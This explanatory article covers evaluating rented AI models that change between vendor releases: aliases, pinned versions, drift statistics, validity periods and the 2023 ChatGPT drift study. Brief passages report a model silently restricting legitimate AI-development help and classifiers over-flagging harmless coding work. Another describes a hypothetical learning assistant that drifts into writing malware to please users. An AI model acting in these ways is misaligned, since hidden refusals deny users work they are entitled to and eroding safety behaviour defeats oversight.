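# Evaluating AI systems that change with each vendor release

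## How hosted AI systems change

Most organisations that use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rent access to it and have no copy of their own. The model runs in a data centre that belongs to its developer or a cloud company, and the customer's software sends text there over the internet and receives text back. The software sends requests for a particular model to an address called an endpoint, following a set of rules called an API (application programming interface). Customers who rent don't need the hardware to run the model, but the vendor can change the system at any time, with or without an announcement.

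Changes to a hosted AI system cause problems for anyone who has to vouch for it. A bank may test a model carefully in March and still rely on the results in September, when the system with the same name may answer differently. A result's validity period is the time for which people can still rely on it, and it depends on which parts of the system have changed since the test. The system's configuration is everything that determines its answers at a given moment, which includes more than the model. A release, or update, is any change to the configuration that the vendor puts into use, announced or not.

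### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's support assistant whether a ticket allows a change of date. Before sending the question to the model, the airline's application adds instructions, some of the earlier conversation and perhaps passages from a database of fare rules (a step called retrieval). If the airline bought the application from a software company that rents the model, two vendors can change what the passenger reads. Small changes in how a vendor handles conversations can also affect the answer. On 30 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company's service for building agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) began condensing long conversations in the background by default.

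The whole bundle then goes to the vendor's endpoint. A router picks the machine that will answer, and sometimes the model. Safety filters, usually smaller models known as classifiers, check the request for dangerous subjects. Anthropic combines filtering and routing in its strongest generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most of the company's applications, a question flagged for cybersecurity goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, and one flagged for biology goes to Opus 5. API customers have to set up such a fallback themselves. A biology test of "Fable 5.2" in the app may therefore include some answers from Opus 5.

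Vendors also change their filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company loosened the biology filter on an earlier model, Fable 5, on 7 August 2026, and that switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its own testing. Another new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Users cannot always tell when a filter is active. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first limited its help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, and later apologised and made the restriction visible.

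The next layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the vendor or the application places ahead of the user's text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* links to a system prompt that applies on the company's website and in its apps, so a tester who uses the API with other instructions is testing a different configuration. The system prompt is also the quickest layer to change. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt late one Sunday night in April 2025, as a stopgap after an update had made the model flatter its users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three occasions that year when users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

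The text then reaches the weights, the billions of numbers set in training that turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sampling settings govern how the system picks one token from those probabilities. The model runs on serving software and chips. Chauvin and colleagues list what a provider might do at this level: change the software or hardware for speed, switch to a lighter model at busy hours, or quietly substitute a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run. The list is not evidence that any particular provider does these things.

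If the model needs to look up a booking, it calls a tool, and the result is added to its input as text. Vendors change these tools too. In September 2026 Google replaced the version of its Antigravity agent that it had offered since May. The new agent edits a file by replacing a range of lines instead of rewriting the whole file. It also has built-in search tools, whereas the old agent had to search with shell commands. A customer who had tested file editing on the old agent would need to test it again, because the new one uses a different procedure.

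### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement dates

Vendors offer two kinds of model names. A pinned version is a dated model version that the vendor promises to serve unchanged until retiring it. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a newer version.

It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that before the 4.6 generation, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias and claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 was the pinned version. Anthropic dropped the dates from 4.6 on, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is a pinned version even though it looks like the old alias. OpenAI calls a pinned version a "snapshot". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, but it lists one undated name, gpt-6-astra, under "snapshots and aliases".

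Google uses four classes of model name. A "stable" name points to one model, a "preview" or "experimental" name to a less settled one, and a "latest" name to the newest. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it swaps the model behind a "latest" name, and states that stable models "usually don't change". Google moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to one model in January 2026 and to another in May. Customers may find it hard to learn where an alias points on a given day. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a post on Google's developer forum, a team with a working product complained that every query about the alias returned only the alias.

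Pinning a model name fixes only part of a hosted system. Anthropic promises in its documentation not to change the weights or configuration of an existing model name, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that these changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. "Configuration" in that promise is evidently narrower than the sense used here. The differences can also be more than minor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later, without changing the names, it repaired an image-encoding fault that had degraded their understanding of pictures. OpenAI rightly advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, in effect acknowledging that results from the first three days no longer held.

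Vendors eventually retire every pinned version, but they differ in how much notice they give. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose name carries the date 29 September 2025, went out of service on 30 November 2026, fourteen months later. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, and warns that it may retire preview models with two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten all of these periods. Yet OpenAI gave notice for GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 and will shut it down on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Either OpenAI no longer counts GPT-4.1 as generally available, or it does not treat the six-month minimum as firm.

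For a tester, what happens to requests after a model's end date matters more than the date itself. At Anthropic, they fail with an error, so the customer finds out at once. Google redirects requests for some models to another model instead. On 8 October 2026 it deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been generally available for eight weeks, and it has since automatically routed requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Software set to use 3.7 still works, and an evaluation of 3.7 still looks relevant, but the answers come from a different model.

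### By accident, by update, by design

AI systems can change by accident, through updates or by design, according to *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025), an interview study with people who build, assess and research these systems.

The image-encoding fault was an accidental change, as are the small shifts that follow work on the serving infrastructure. A system's results can also get worse when nobody has changed the system, because its inputs have changed. The grocery delivery service Instacart used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted people's shopping habits. The property company Zillow kept buying houses using valuations from an algorithm it had not adjusted to a changing market, and lost $304 million. Brecker and colleagues cite both as cases in which the owner noticed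 too late.

A deliberate update is in principle the easiest kind of change to handle, because the vendor knows the day it took effect and can tell customers to test again. A system designed to change continually, such as Netflix's recommender, has no such date. It keeps learning from what viewers do, so any test describes an earlier state of the system. Rented language models mostly do not learn in this way, because the weights behind a pinned model name stay fixed while people use it. The distinction is less clear in consumer products. ChatGPT has a memory feature that carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones, and OpenAI has used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers as a signal in training. Training on ratings is also a form of learning from use, but its effects reach users in batches, as updates.

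### The pace of releases

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024. By the following May, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o for all of them.

In 2026 vendors more often gave new versions new numbers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* dates that model to 9 June, and the page for its successor gives 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Google released its Flash models at even shorter intervals.

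| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 20 |

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol. A new version does not force users to switch at once. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping all three Fable versions until at least a year after their release dates. Models also still change without a new version number. Between June and September, Fable 5 launched, had its service interrupted, returned with a new classifier and, in August, received a looser biology filter, all under the same name. OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026, and moved its alias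 chat-latest to a newer snapshot in June, August and October.

### Evaluations, chance and false alarms

An evaluation tests a system by giving it a set of inputs, scoring its answers, and combining the scores into a result such as "85% correct". The grader can be a person, a program that compares answers with a key, or another AI model. A point-in-time evaluation tests one configuration on one date, with no later check. Vendors run their own evaluations before a release and also try new versions on the public. OpenAI, for example, gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, so two people using the same product at the same time can get different models during a trial.

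To find out whether a system has changed, one would like to ask the same question twice and compare the answers. This does not work, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently when nothing has changed. Part of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible next token i a score z_i, and the system draws a token at random with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

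where T is the temperature. Say there are only two candidates, with scores 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first comes up 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 it comes up 88% of the time, and at T = 2 only 62%. As T approaches zero the top candidate wins every draw, which is why testers have liked to set the temperature to zero. That option is disappearing. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, Anthropic removed the setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and Google declared it deprecated in July.

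Even a temperature of zero does not make answers fully repeatable. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025 and recorded the log probabilities of the possible next tokens. These values varied around their averages from one request to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, a variation of that size can determine which one the model selects, and the rest of the answer depends on that token.

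Because scores vary by chance, a tester needs a statistical test to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. For example, a model might get 85 out of 100 questions right in March and 80 out of another 100 of the same kind in June. The test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Under that assumption, the March and June labels are arbitrary, so the tester can pool all 200 results, shuffle them, split them into two groups of 100 and measure the gap between the groups' scores. The tester repeats this many thousands of times, and the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value. Here it is about 0.46, which means that chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more nearly half the time, so the drop is not good evidence that the model changed. With 1,000 questions on each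 date and the same percentages, the p-value is about 0.004, which makes chance a poor explanation.

A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if the system had not changed. It is not the probability that the system is unchanged. The tester chooses a significance level in advance, often 0.05, and declares a change when the p-value falls below it. At 0.05, about one test in twenty of an unchanged system gives a false alarm. That rate may be tolerable for a single test, but a customer who checks an unchanged endpoint every day can expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter level of 0.001 cuts this to roughly one every three years, though a test with the same number of questions will then miss more small, real changes.

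## Why one evaluation cannot vouch for later releases

The case for testing a system again rests on four premises: an evaluation result describes the configuration that the tester ran, vendors change configurations, customers often cannot see when they do, and a change that looks small can alter the property that the test measured. If all four are true, a result from March does not support a claim about the system in September unless someone gives a reason to think that it still applies.

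The March result may have been correct, and the September system may be better. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, treats the problem as partly grammatical. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true because it reports a dated observation. "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about the present, so it can become false even if the experiment was sound.

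### Do the premises hold?

An evaluation result applies to a particular configuration, which many people define too narrowly. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured how the software around a model affects safety by running models directly and then inside scaffolds, programs that call a model several times to complete a task. One simple scaffold, which splits the input and then combines the partial answers, caused about one extra safety failure for every 14 queries. That figure applies to one mix of four benchmarks, and part of the effect may come from test instructions that did not fit the scaffold. Still, a tester who reports only the model's name omits software that changed the score by about seven percentage points in this test.

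Vendors change their configurations, so published research can be out of date when it appears. Iacono examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. At publication, the median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days, and 35 of the 40 studies included a model family that already had a public successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety, so these numbers don't estimate the state of the whole field.

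*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model developers to see whether customers can see the changes. All nine offered versioned model names. Five documented names that a customer could pin, and two published a list showing which version each alias pointed to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model now in service is the one described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name deepseek-chat for several versions since May 2024. It recorded changes of this kind in its changelog, but a reader who finds only the name in a study cannot tell which version the researchers used. Researchers are partly to blame, because only seven of Iacono's 40 studies gave a precise identifier.

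One person did the scoring for *Silent Updates*, although a co-author audited the evidence and both looked for counterexamples to every score of zero across the sample. The finding shows that customers have to trust what vendors tell them about whether one model has been substituted for another, but it does not measure how often vendors do this.

Examples are enough to establish the remaining premise, that a small change *can* alter the tested property. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's formatting but not its meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu and Wu, 2024) gives a medical example in which retraining a model on data from new sites significantly worsened its performance at the original site. So the size of an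 edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect. But these cases don't show how often ordinary updates do this kind of damage, which a customer needs to know to decide how often to retest.

### Pinning, vendor testing and improvement

A customer can avoid much of the problem by pinning a version. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the pinned gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and detected no changes, so stability is evidently achievable. But the vendor can still change the filters and routing around a pinned version, and when it retires that version, the customer has to accept several releases' worth of changes at once. Pinning is still worth doing because it lets the customer choose, within limits, when to evaluate next.

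Vendors also test their releases. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven publish quantitative safety results and six compare the safety of successive versions. These results are useful, but they cannot replace a customer's own tests, because the vendor does not know, for example, an airline's fare rules or the instructions that the airline's application adds to each question. Vendors' tests also miss some faults, such as the image-encoding fault in GPT-6 Sol.

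The objection that most updates are improvements is harder to answer, because it is probably true. If a new version is better on the whole, a good result for the old one should still count for something, and there is some mathematics on how much.

### What old evidence is worth

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an operator who replaces safety software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with a system that is supposed to be better. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's probability of failing when called upon is at most 0.001, and 90% sure that the new system is no more likely to fail than the old one.

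Many probability distributions are compatible with those two beliefs. Littlewood and colleagues take the least favourable, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. Before anyone has tested the new system, the highest expected failure probability is

$$E[p_B] = 1 - (c - \alpha)(1 - p^*)$$

where c is the confidence that the new system is no worse (0.9), α is the doubt about the old system (0.01) and p* is the old system's bound (0.001). The answer is 0.11, more than a hundred times the old system's bound. The two doubts together leave room for an 11% chance that the new system always fails, and so far nothing rules this out.

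A few tests of the new system quickly lower the worst-case expected probability of failure, because a very bad system is unlikely to pass them. A system that fails half the time has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests. After ten tests without a failure, the worst-case expectation falls to 0.005, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104. An assessor who knew nothing about the old system, and initially treated every failure probability as equally likely, would still expect 0.083 after ten passes. The old evidence is therefore valuable, but only in combination with some new evidence.

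Two cautions apply when using this calculation for rented language models. It assumes that the tests represent real use and that the new system passes all of them, and the second assumption is unrealistic for a chatbot that gets 85% of questions right. The 90% confidence also has to be about the specific property being evaluated. A higher average benchmark score is weak support for being 90% sure that a model still refuses a particular kind of dangerous request. For bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure, which would raise the untested worst case from 0.11 to 0.51.

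*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts when operating conditions change. Its example is a self-driving car that has done well in winter and now has to drive in summer, which the assessor is 90% sure is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stays the same throughout, and the paper leaves software updates to future work, so it gives no basis for applying this eight-to-one ratio to a new model version.

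### When to carry a result over

In aviation, the applicant bears the burden of proof after a change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools used in aircraft development. Under DO-330, a change invalidates the earlier approval unless the applicant shows that the approval still holds. Most AI governance documents, by contrast, have no expiry conditions.

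The aviation default seems right for rented AI too, but voiding every result after every change would be unworkable. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) sensibly proposes that an update reopen only the parts of the argument whose subject, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules usually remain valid, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the tested build has changed materially.

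*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for AI assurance, keeps evidence in a register. Each entry records a claim, the test behind it, the exact configuration, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists the components the evidence depends on and how critical each one is. When a component changes, the assessor looks up the affected entries. Some need only a note of the change, others need a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, and others need a new test.

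Suppose the airline's assistant gets a new search tool for fare rules. The airline should rerun its test of fare answers, but can probably keep its earlier result on whether the assistant stays polite. If the vendor has retrained the model, neither result is reliable, because fine-tuning usually alters all the weights and, as Chauvin and colleagues note, training in one domain can affect answers in another. The register therefore works best for changes to the components around the model, and it depends on the vendor announcing them.

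A customer who knows what changed, and can explain why the tested behaviour doesn't depend on it, has good grounds for keeping a result. Otherwise the customer needs to rerun at least a sample of the old test on the new version, large enough to detect a loss that would matter. How much to repeat also depends on the kind of claim. Iacono expects accuracy scores, rankings and refusal rates to go out of date quickly, and findings about people, such as how far students trust a chatbot, to last longer. This proposal seems plausible, but nobody has yet validated it as a schedule.

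### What assessors find difficult

Professional assessors of AI systems faced these problems before rented chatbots were common. Brecker and colleagues held 25 interviews with 26 experts between August and November 2022 for their study of AI impermanence, published in November 2025. Fourteen of the experts were technical specialists from industry, eight were researchers and four were assessors. Most worked in Europe. The interviews ended the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the examples mostly concern systems that a company trains and retrains for itself.

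Brecker and colleagues group their findings by the assessment stages in the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. Assessors select what to examine, gather evidence (determination), decide whether it justifies a certificate (review and attestation) and later check that the certificate still holds (surveillance). The study identifies eight implications of changing systems, all in the last three stages.

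Three of the challenges concern identifying and understanding changes. Assessors struggle to distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones, and several interviewees said that organisations avoid retraining for this reason. Assessors also cannot anticipate most changes in the outside world, because the data that would reveal them do not exist yet. Finally, they have trouble working out what a retrained model has learned, because they cannot fully explain how a complex model reaches its answers.

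Three other problems affect the certificate itself. Rare cases may appear only after approval. In one health project, developers trained a system to detect illnesses from the way people walk. When the system was used on a patient with a rare illness, they first suspected a faulty sensor. Bias that developers have removed can return with new data, and human reviewers may miss it because they have come to trust the system. A certificate also has limited force when the owner extends the system to another region or organisation.

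The two implications for surveillance bear most directly on later releases. The first is that the validity of an assessment depends on users and surroundings as well as on the system. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A customer with four questions of the first kind for every one of the second can expect about 84% correct. If the proportions reverse, the figure drops to 62%, although the vendor has changed nothing. The second implication is that self-learning systems change by design, so surveillance has to allow for substantial change instead of treating it as an exception.

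Interviewees said they often had to reassess the entire system after a round of learning. The difference between this and the proposals for partial retesting comes mostly from the kind of change involved, because someone who replaces a tool knows where the change is, whereas someone who retrains a model does not. The interviews show what experienced people find hard about keeping certificates current, but not how often certificates fail in practice.

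### A worked validity period

Brecker and colleagues advise against setting a fixed validity period, such as three years, without considering the particular system. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) likewise argues that evidence decays at different speeds, often in sudden drops, so different systems need recertifying at different intervals. Neither gives a number, but a rough calculation is possible.

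Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored 189 endpoints from outside, detected 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of no change within t years is

$$P(\text{no change}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With λ = 0.86, the chance that nothing has changed is 65% after six months and 42% after twelve. A customer who wants that chance to be at least 90% should test again after about 45 days.

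The pooled rate hides large differences between providers, though.

| Provider | Detected changes | Endpoint-years | No change in 6 months | No change in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 33% | 11% |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 39% | 15% |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 84% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | at least 80% | at least 65% |
| All ten providers | 37 | 42.8 | 65% | 42% |

The OpenAI row needs a different calculation because seeing no changes does not prove that the rate is zero. The table uses the upper limit at 95% confidence, about 0.43 changes a year. The xAI estimate rests on a single change and could easily be far off. For a Fireworks customer, the 90% period shrinks from 45 days to about 18.

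Pooling can even give the wrong answer for the average endpoint. Suppose half of all endpoints change an average of 2.2 times a year and the other half never change. The mean rate is 1.1 changes a year, which implies 33% will be unchanged after a year. The true share is 56%, because 11% of the first half and all of the second will be unchanged.

The calculation is also weaker evidence about validity than it seems. Chauvin and colleagues monitored each endpoint for an average of only 83 days, so the twelve-month figures are extrapolations. Their method can miss changes, including some in filters or tools, and it can detect changes that don't affect a given customer. If only one change in four affected the tested property, the pooled chance that a result still held after six months would be about 90% instead of 65%. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it would differ between properties.

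For these reasons, a fixed schedule works better as a backup than as the main rule for when to reassess. Zhao recommends setting a review date, listing the changes that trigger an earlier reassessment, and monitoring lightly between the fuller tests. The list should include changes to the grader, since a new scoring model can change a result even when the system stays the same.

### Systems that learn in use

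All of this assumes that there are distinct versions to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that has none, because its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before launch, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to refusals because they really are security professionals, and the assistant learns that complying satisfies users. After thousands of such conversations, it refuses less often. The evaluation no longer describes its behavior, even though nobody has attacked it or released an update.

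This is a thought experiment. In a January 2026 article, the Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. Regulated medicine has also been cautious. Wu and Wu found that under 2% of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported retraining on new data. Brecker and colleagues object to keeping learning systems off the market merely because they are hard to assess, since a frozen system can also become unreliable as the world changes. They have a point, but assessors can at least repeat a test on the same system if it is frozen.

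Constant testing does not fully solve the problem, because a system that learns from every conversation may also learn from the tests. Evaluators could test a frozen copy, but the original would keep changing. The Initiative's article suggests logging what a system has learned and automatically retesting it if it drifts past set limits from its tested state. The article says these ideas are undeveloped.

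The drift is hard to measure because the test data may change along with the model. If a hospital's system scores higher this year, the model may have improved or the patients may have become easier to diagnose. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA, proposes measuring three things separately. "Learning" is the model's improvement on current data, "potential" is the shift in performance that comes from the data, and "retention" is how much earlier knowledge survives each modification. In their simulations, models coped well with gradual changes in the patient population, but rapid changes forced a trade-off between learning from new data and retaining earlier knowledge.

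Memory raises a different problem that already exists. A chatbot that stores facts about each user can give two people different answers with identical weights. The Initiative's article treats this as the milder case, because a developer can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. That is right about repairs, but memory complicates testing because it is part of the configuration, so every user has a slightly different one. An evaluator with a new account tests a configuration that no long-standing user has.

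The evaluator can instead test a sample of realistic memories and make a claim about a population of users. Zhao's example of such a claim is that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations, with 95% confidence. An estimate of 1.8% would not be enough if the upper confidence limit were 2.9%. Conversations that share a memory also provide less information than independent ones. For n conversations, with m from each user and a correlation ρ between outcomes for the same user, the equivalent number of independent conversations is roughly

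$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

A test of 2,000 conversations, 20 from each of 100 users, gives about as much information as 417 independent conversations if the correlation between conversations with the same user is 0.2. The result also applies only to the memories the system had stored for those users on the day of the test, and those memories grow with every conversation.

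## Behaviour drift and what can be mistaken for it

A customer who repeats a test after six months may get a lower score for several reasons. The vendor may have changed the system, users may be asking harder questions, the correct answers may have changed, or the grader may have become stricter. A drop of a few points can also be due to chance. The customer needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy, because going back to an older model version will not help if only the grader has changed.

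### What counts as drift

Behaviour drift is a lasting change in how a system under the same name responds to the same inputs. Let p_t(y|x) be the probability that the system gives answer y to input x at time t. Behaviour has drifted between two dates if these probabilities differ for some inputs and stay different. A temporary change during an outage is not drift. Two answers may also differ only because the system picks its words at random, which is not drift because the probabilities are the same for both.

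A test score depends on more than these probabilities. Let D_t(x) be the share of the test, or of real use, that input x makes up, and let g_t(x, y) be the mark that answer y earns. The expected score is

$$S_t = \sum_x D_t(x) \sum_y p_t(y \mid x)\, g_t(x, y)$$

Only a change in p is behaviour drift. A change in D is input drift, as when more passengers ask the airline's assistant about group bookings during a holiday season. The marks g can change for two reasons. In concept drift, the correct answer to an old question changes, for example because the airline rewrites its fare rules. In grader drift, the grader gives the same answer a different mark under the same rules.

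A system can also drift without losing any ability. Drift is a change in the system's answers to particular inputs, whereas an ability is something the system can do if asked in a suitable way. A model that starts formatting its answers differently may be as capable as before, though the change can still break software that reads the old format.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

Much of the public argument about drift goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to 4. Confino (2023) reported the result in *Fortune* as a fall from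 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that says "prime" by default gets almost everything right and a model that says "composite" by default gets almost everything wrong, even if neither checks a single number. Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability d whatever the number, and a share π of the test numbers are prime. Its accuracy is

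$$A = \pi d + (1 - \pi)(1 - d)$$

If a model answers "prime" at a fixed rate regardless of the number, its accuracy on a test containing only primes equals that rate. A change in the rate from 97.6% to 2.4% therefore produces the whole headline result. If half the test numbers are composite, accuracy is 50% whatever the rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor then ran the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so they judged the two equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August 2023 and added 500 composite numbers of their own. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version. The revised paper also gives the answers for primes and composites separately, which lets us work out the following.

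| GPT-4 version | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The column for primes reproduces the original figures exactly. A model with a fixed default would score about the same as June's 51.1%. But March's 84% is too high for a model that only guesses, so the change of default explains the first headline but not the whole change.

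The two teams disagree partly because they tested different composite numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes with no factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are of this kind. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from that range, so most had a small factor, and the March version could often find it. For example, it correctly rejected 16,450 because it is even, although it wrongly treated 4,323 as not divisible by 3. The March model therefore had modest skill at spotting easy composites, which the June model did not show when given the same prompt.

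Most of the loss coincided with a change in how the model answered. The June version ignored the instruction to think step by step and replied with one word. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, the March version did not write out its working and scored 59.6%, a loss about three quarters as large as the 33-point drop between versions. A second task supports this reading. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose slightly, from 27% to 32%, without it.

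Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such changes to how developers build chatbots. Models acquire their abilities in pre-training, a long and expensive process that developers do not repeat for an update. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and more frequent, then shapes how the models respond. Abilities should therefore stay much the same while behaviour varies. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the old capability.

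That argument is convincing for the study's programming test. The share of GPT-4's answers that an online judge accepted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the judge accepted 70% of the June version's answers. The test had only 50 problems, so solving nine more than the earlier version is weak evidence that the code had improved, but there is no sign that it had become worse. The argument is less complete for the primes, since neither team reported a prompt that brought the June version back to 84%.

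Format can also produce an apparent gain. On a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. In one case that Chen and colleagues examined, the March model had found the right answer, but the surrounding software returned an error because the response wasn't in the format it required. For a customer with the same software, the June version would have worked better in that product, but the higher score would not have shown that the model's knowledge had grown thirtyfold.

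Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice to measure how much its answers varied by chance. The March and June versions gave different answers to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7%. Both figures are far below 27%, so chance is a poor explanation for the change. This check takes one extra run per version, and without it a tester cannot tell how many changed answers to expect from chance.

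The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered side by side. A customer who had pinned the March snapshot could have avoided the June behaviour until OpenAI retired the older version. Only people whose product or alias switched automatically to the newest version saw the behaviour change under the same model name. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these people had a real grievance, because a prompt that took weeks to develop can stop working even if the model is no less capable.

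### When the world changes

The accuracy of Instacart's model fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, but a change in the model did not cause the fall. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, explains that the model predicted whether a product would be on the shelf at a particular shop, and that when the score was low, the app suggested the customer choose a replacement.

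A frozen copy of that model would have given the same prediction for the same inputs in February and in late March, but the shops had changed. Customers were stockpiling toilet paper, hand gel and eggs, so orders contained a different mix of products (input drift), and products that used to be in stock almost every day were now often missing (concept drift). Instacart describes the second effect, saying that stock levels fluctuated so quickly that the model could not keep up.

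Instacart's engineers responded by training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, recalculating its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuning its settings. The shorter training period was a compromise, because the data reflected current habits better but there was less of it. By June, the measure was back to about 85%. Each of these fixes was also a release, so a change in the world led to a deliberate change in the model's behaviour, which needed its own evaluation.

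The same thing happens to rented language models on a smaller scale. If the airline abolishes its fee for date changes, an assistant with the old rules in its instructions will give the same answer as last month, which will now be wrong. If the tester finds that the new answers match the stored ones and only the answer key has changed, the behaviour has not drifted, and the airline needs to update its rules database rather than its model. With input drift, the score for each type of question stays level while the overall score moves, as in Zhao's example of the two sets of reading questions.

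### When the grader changes

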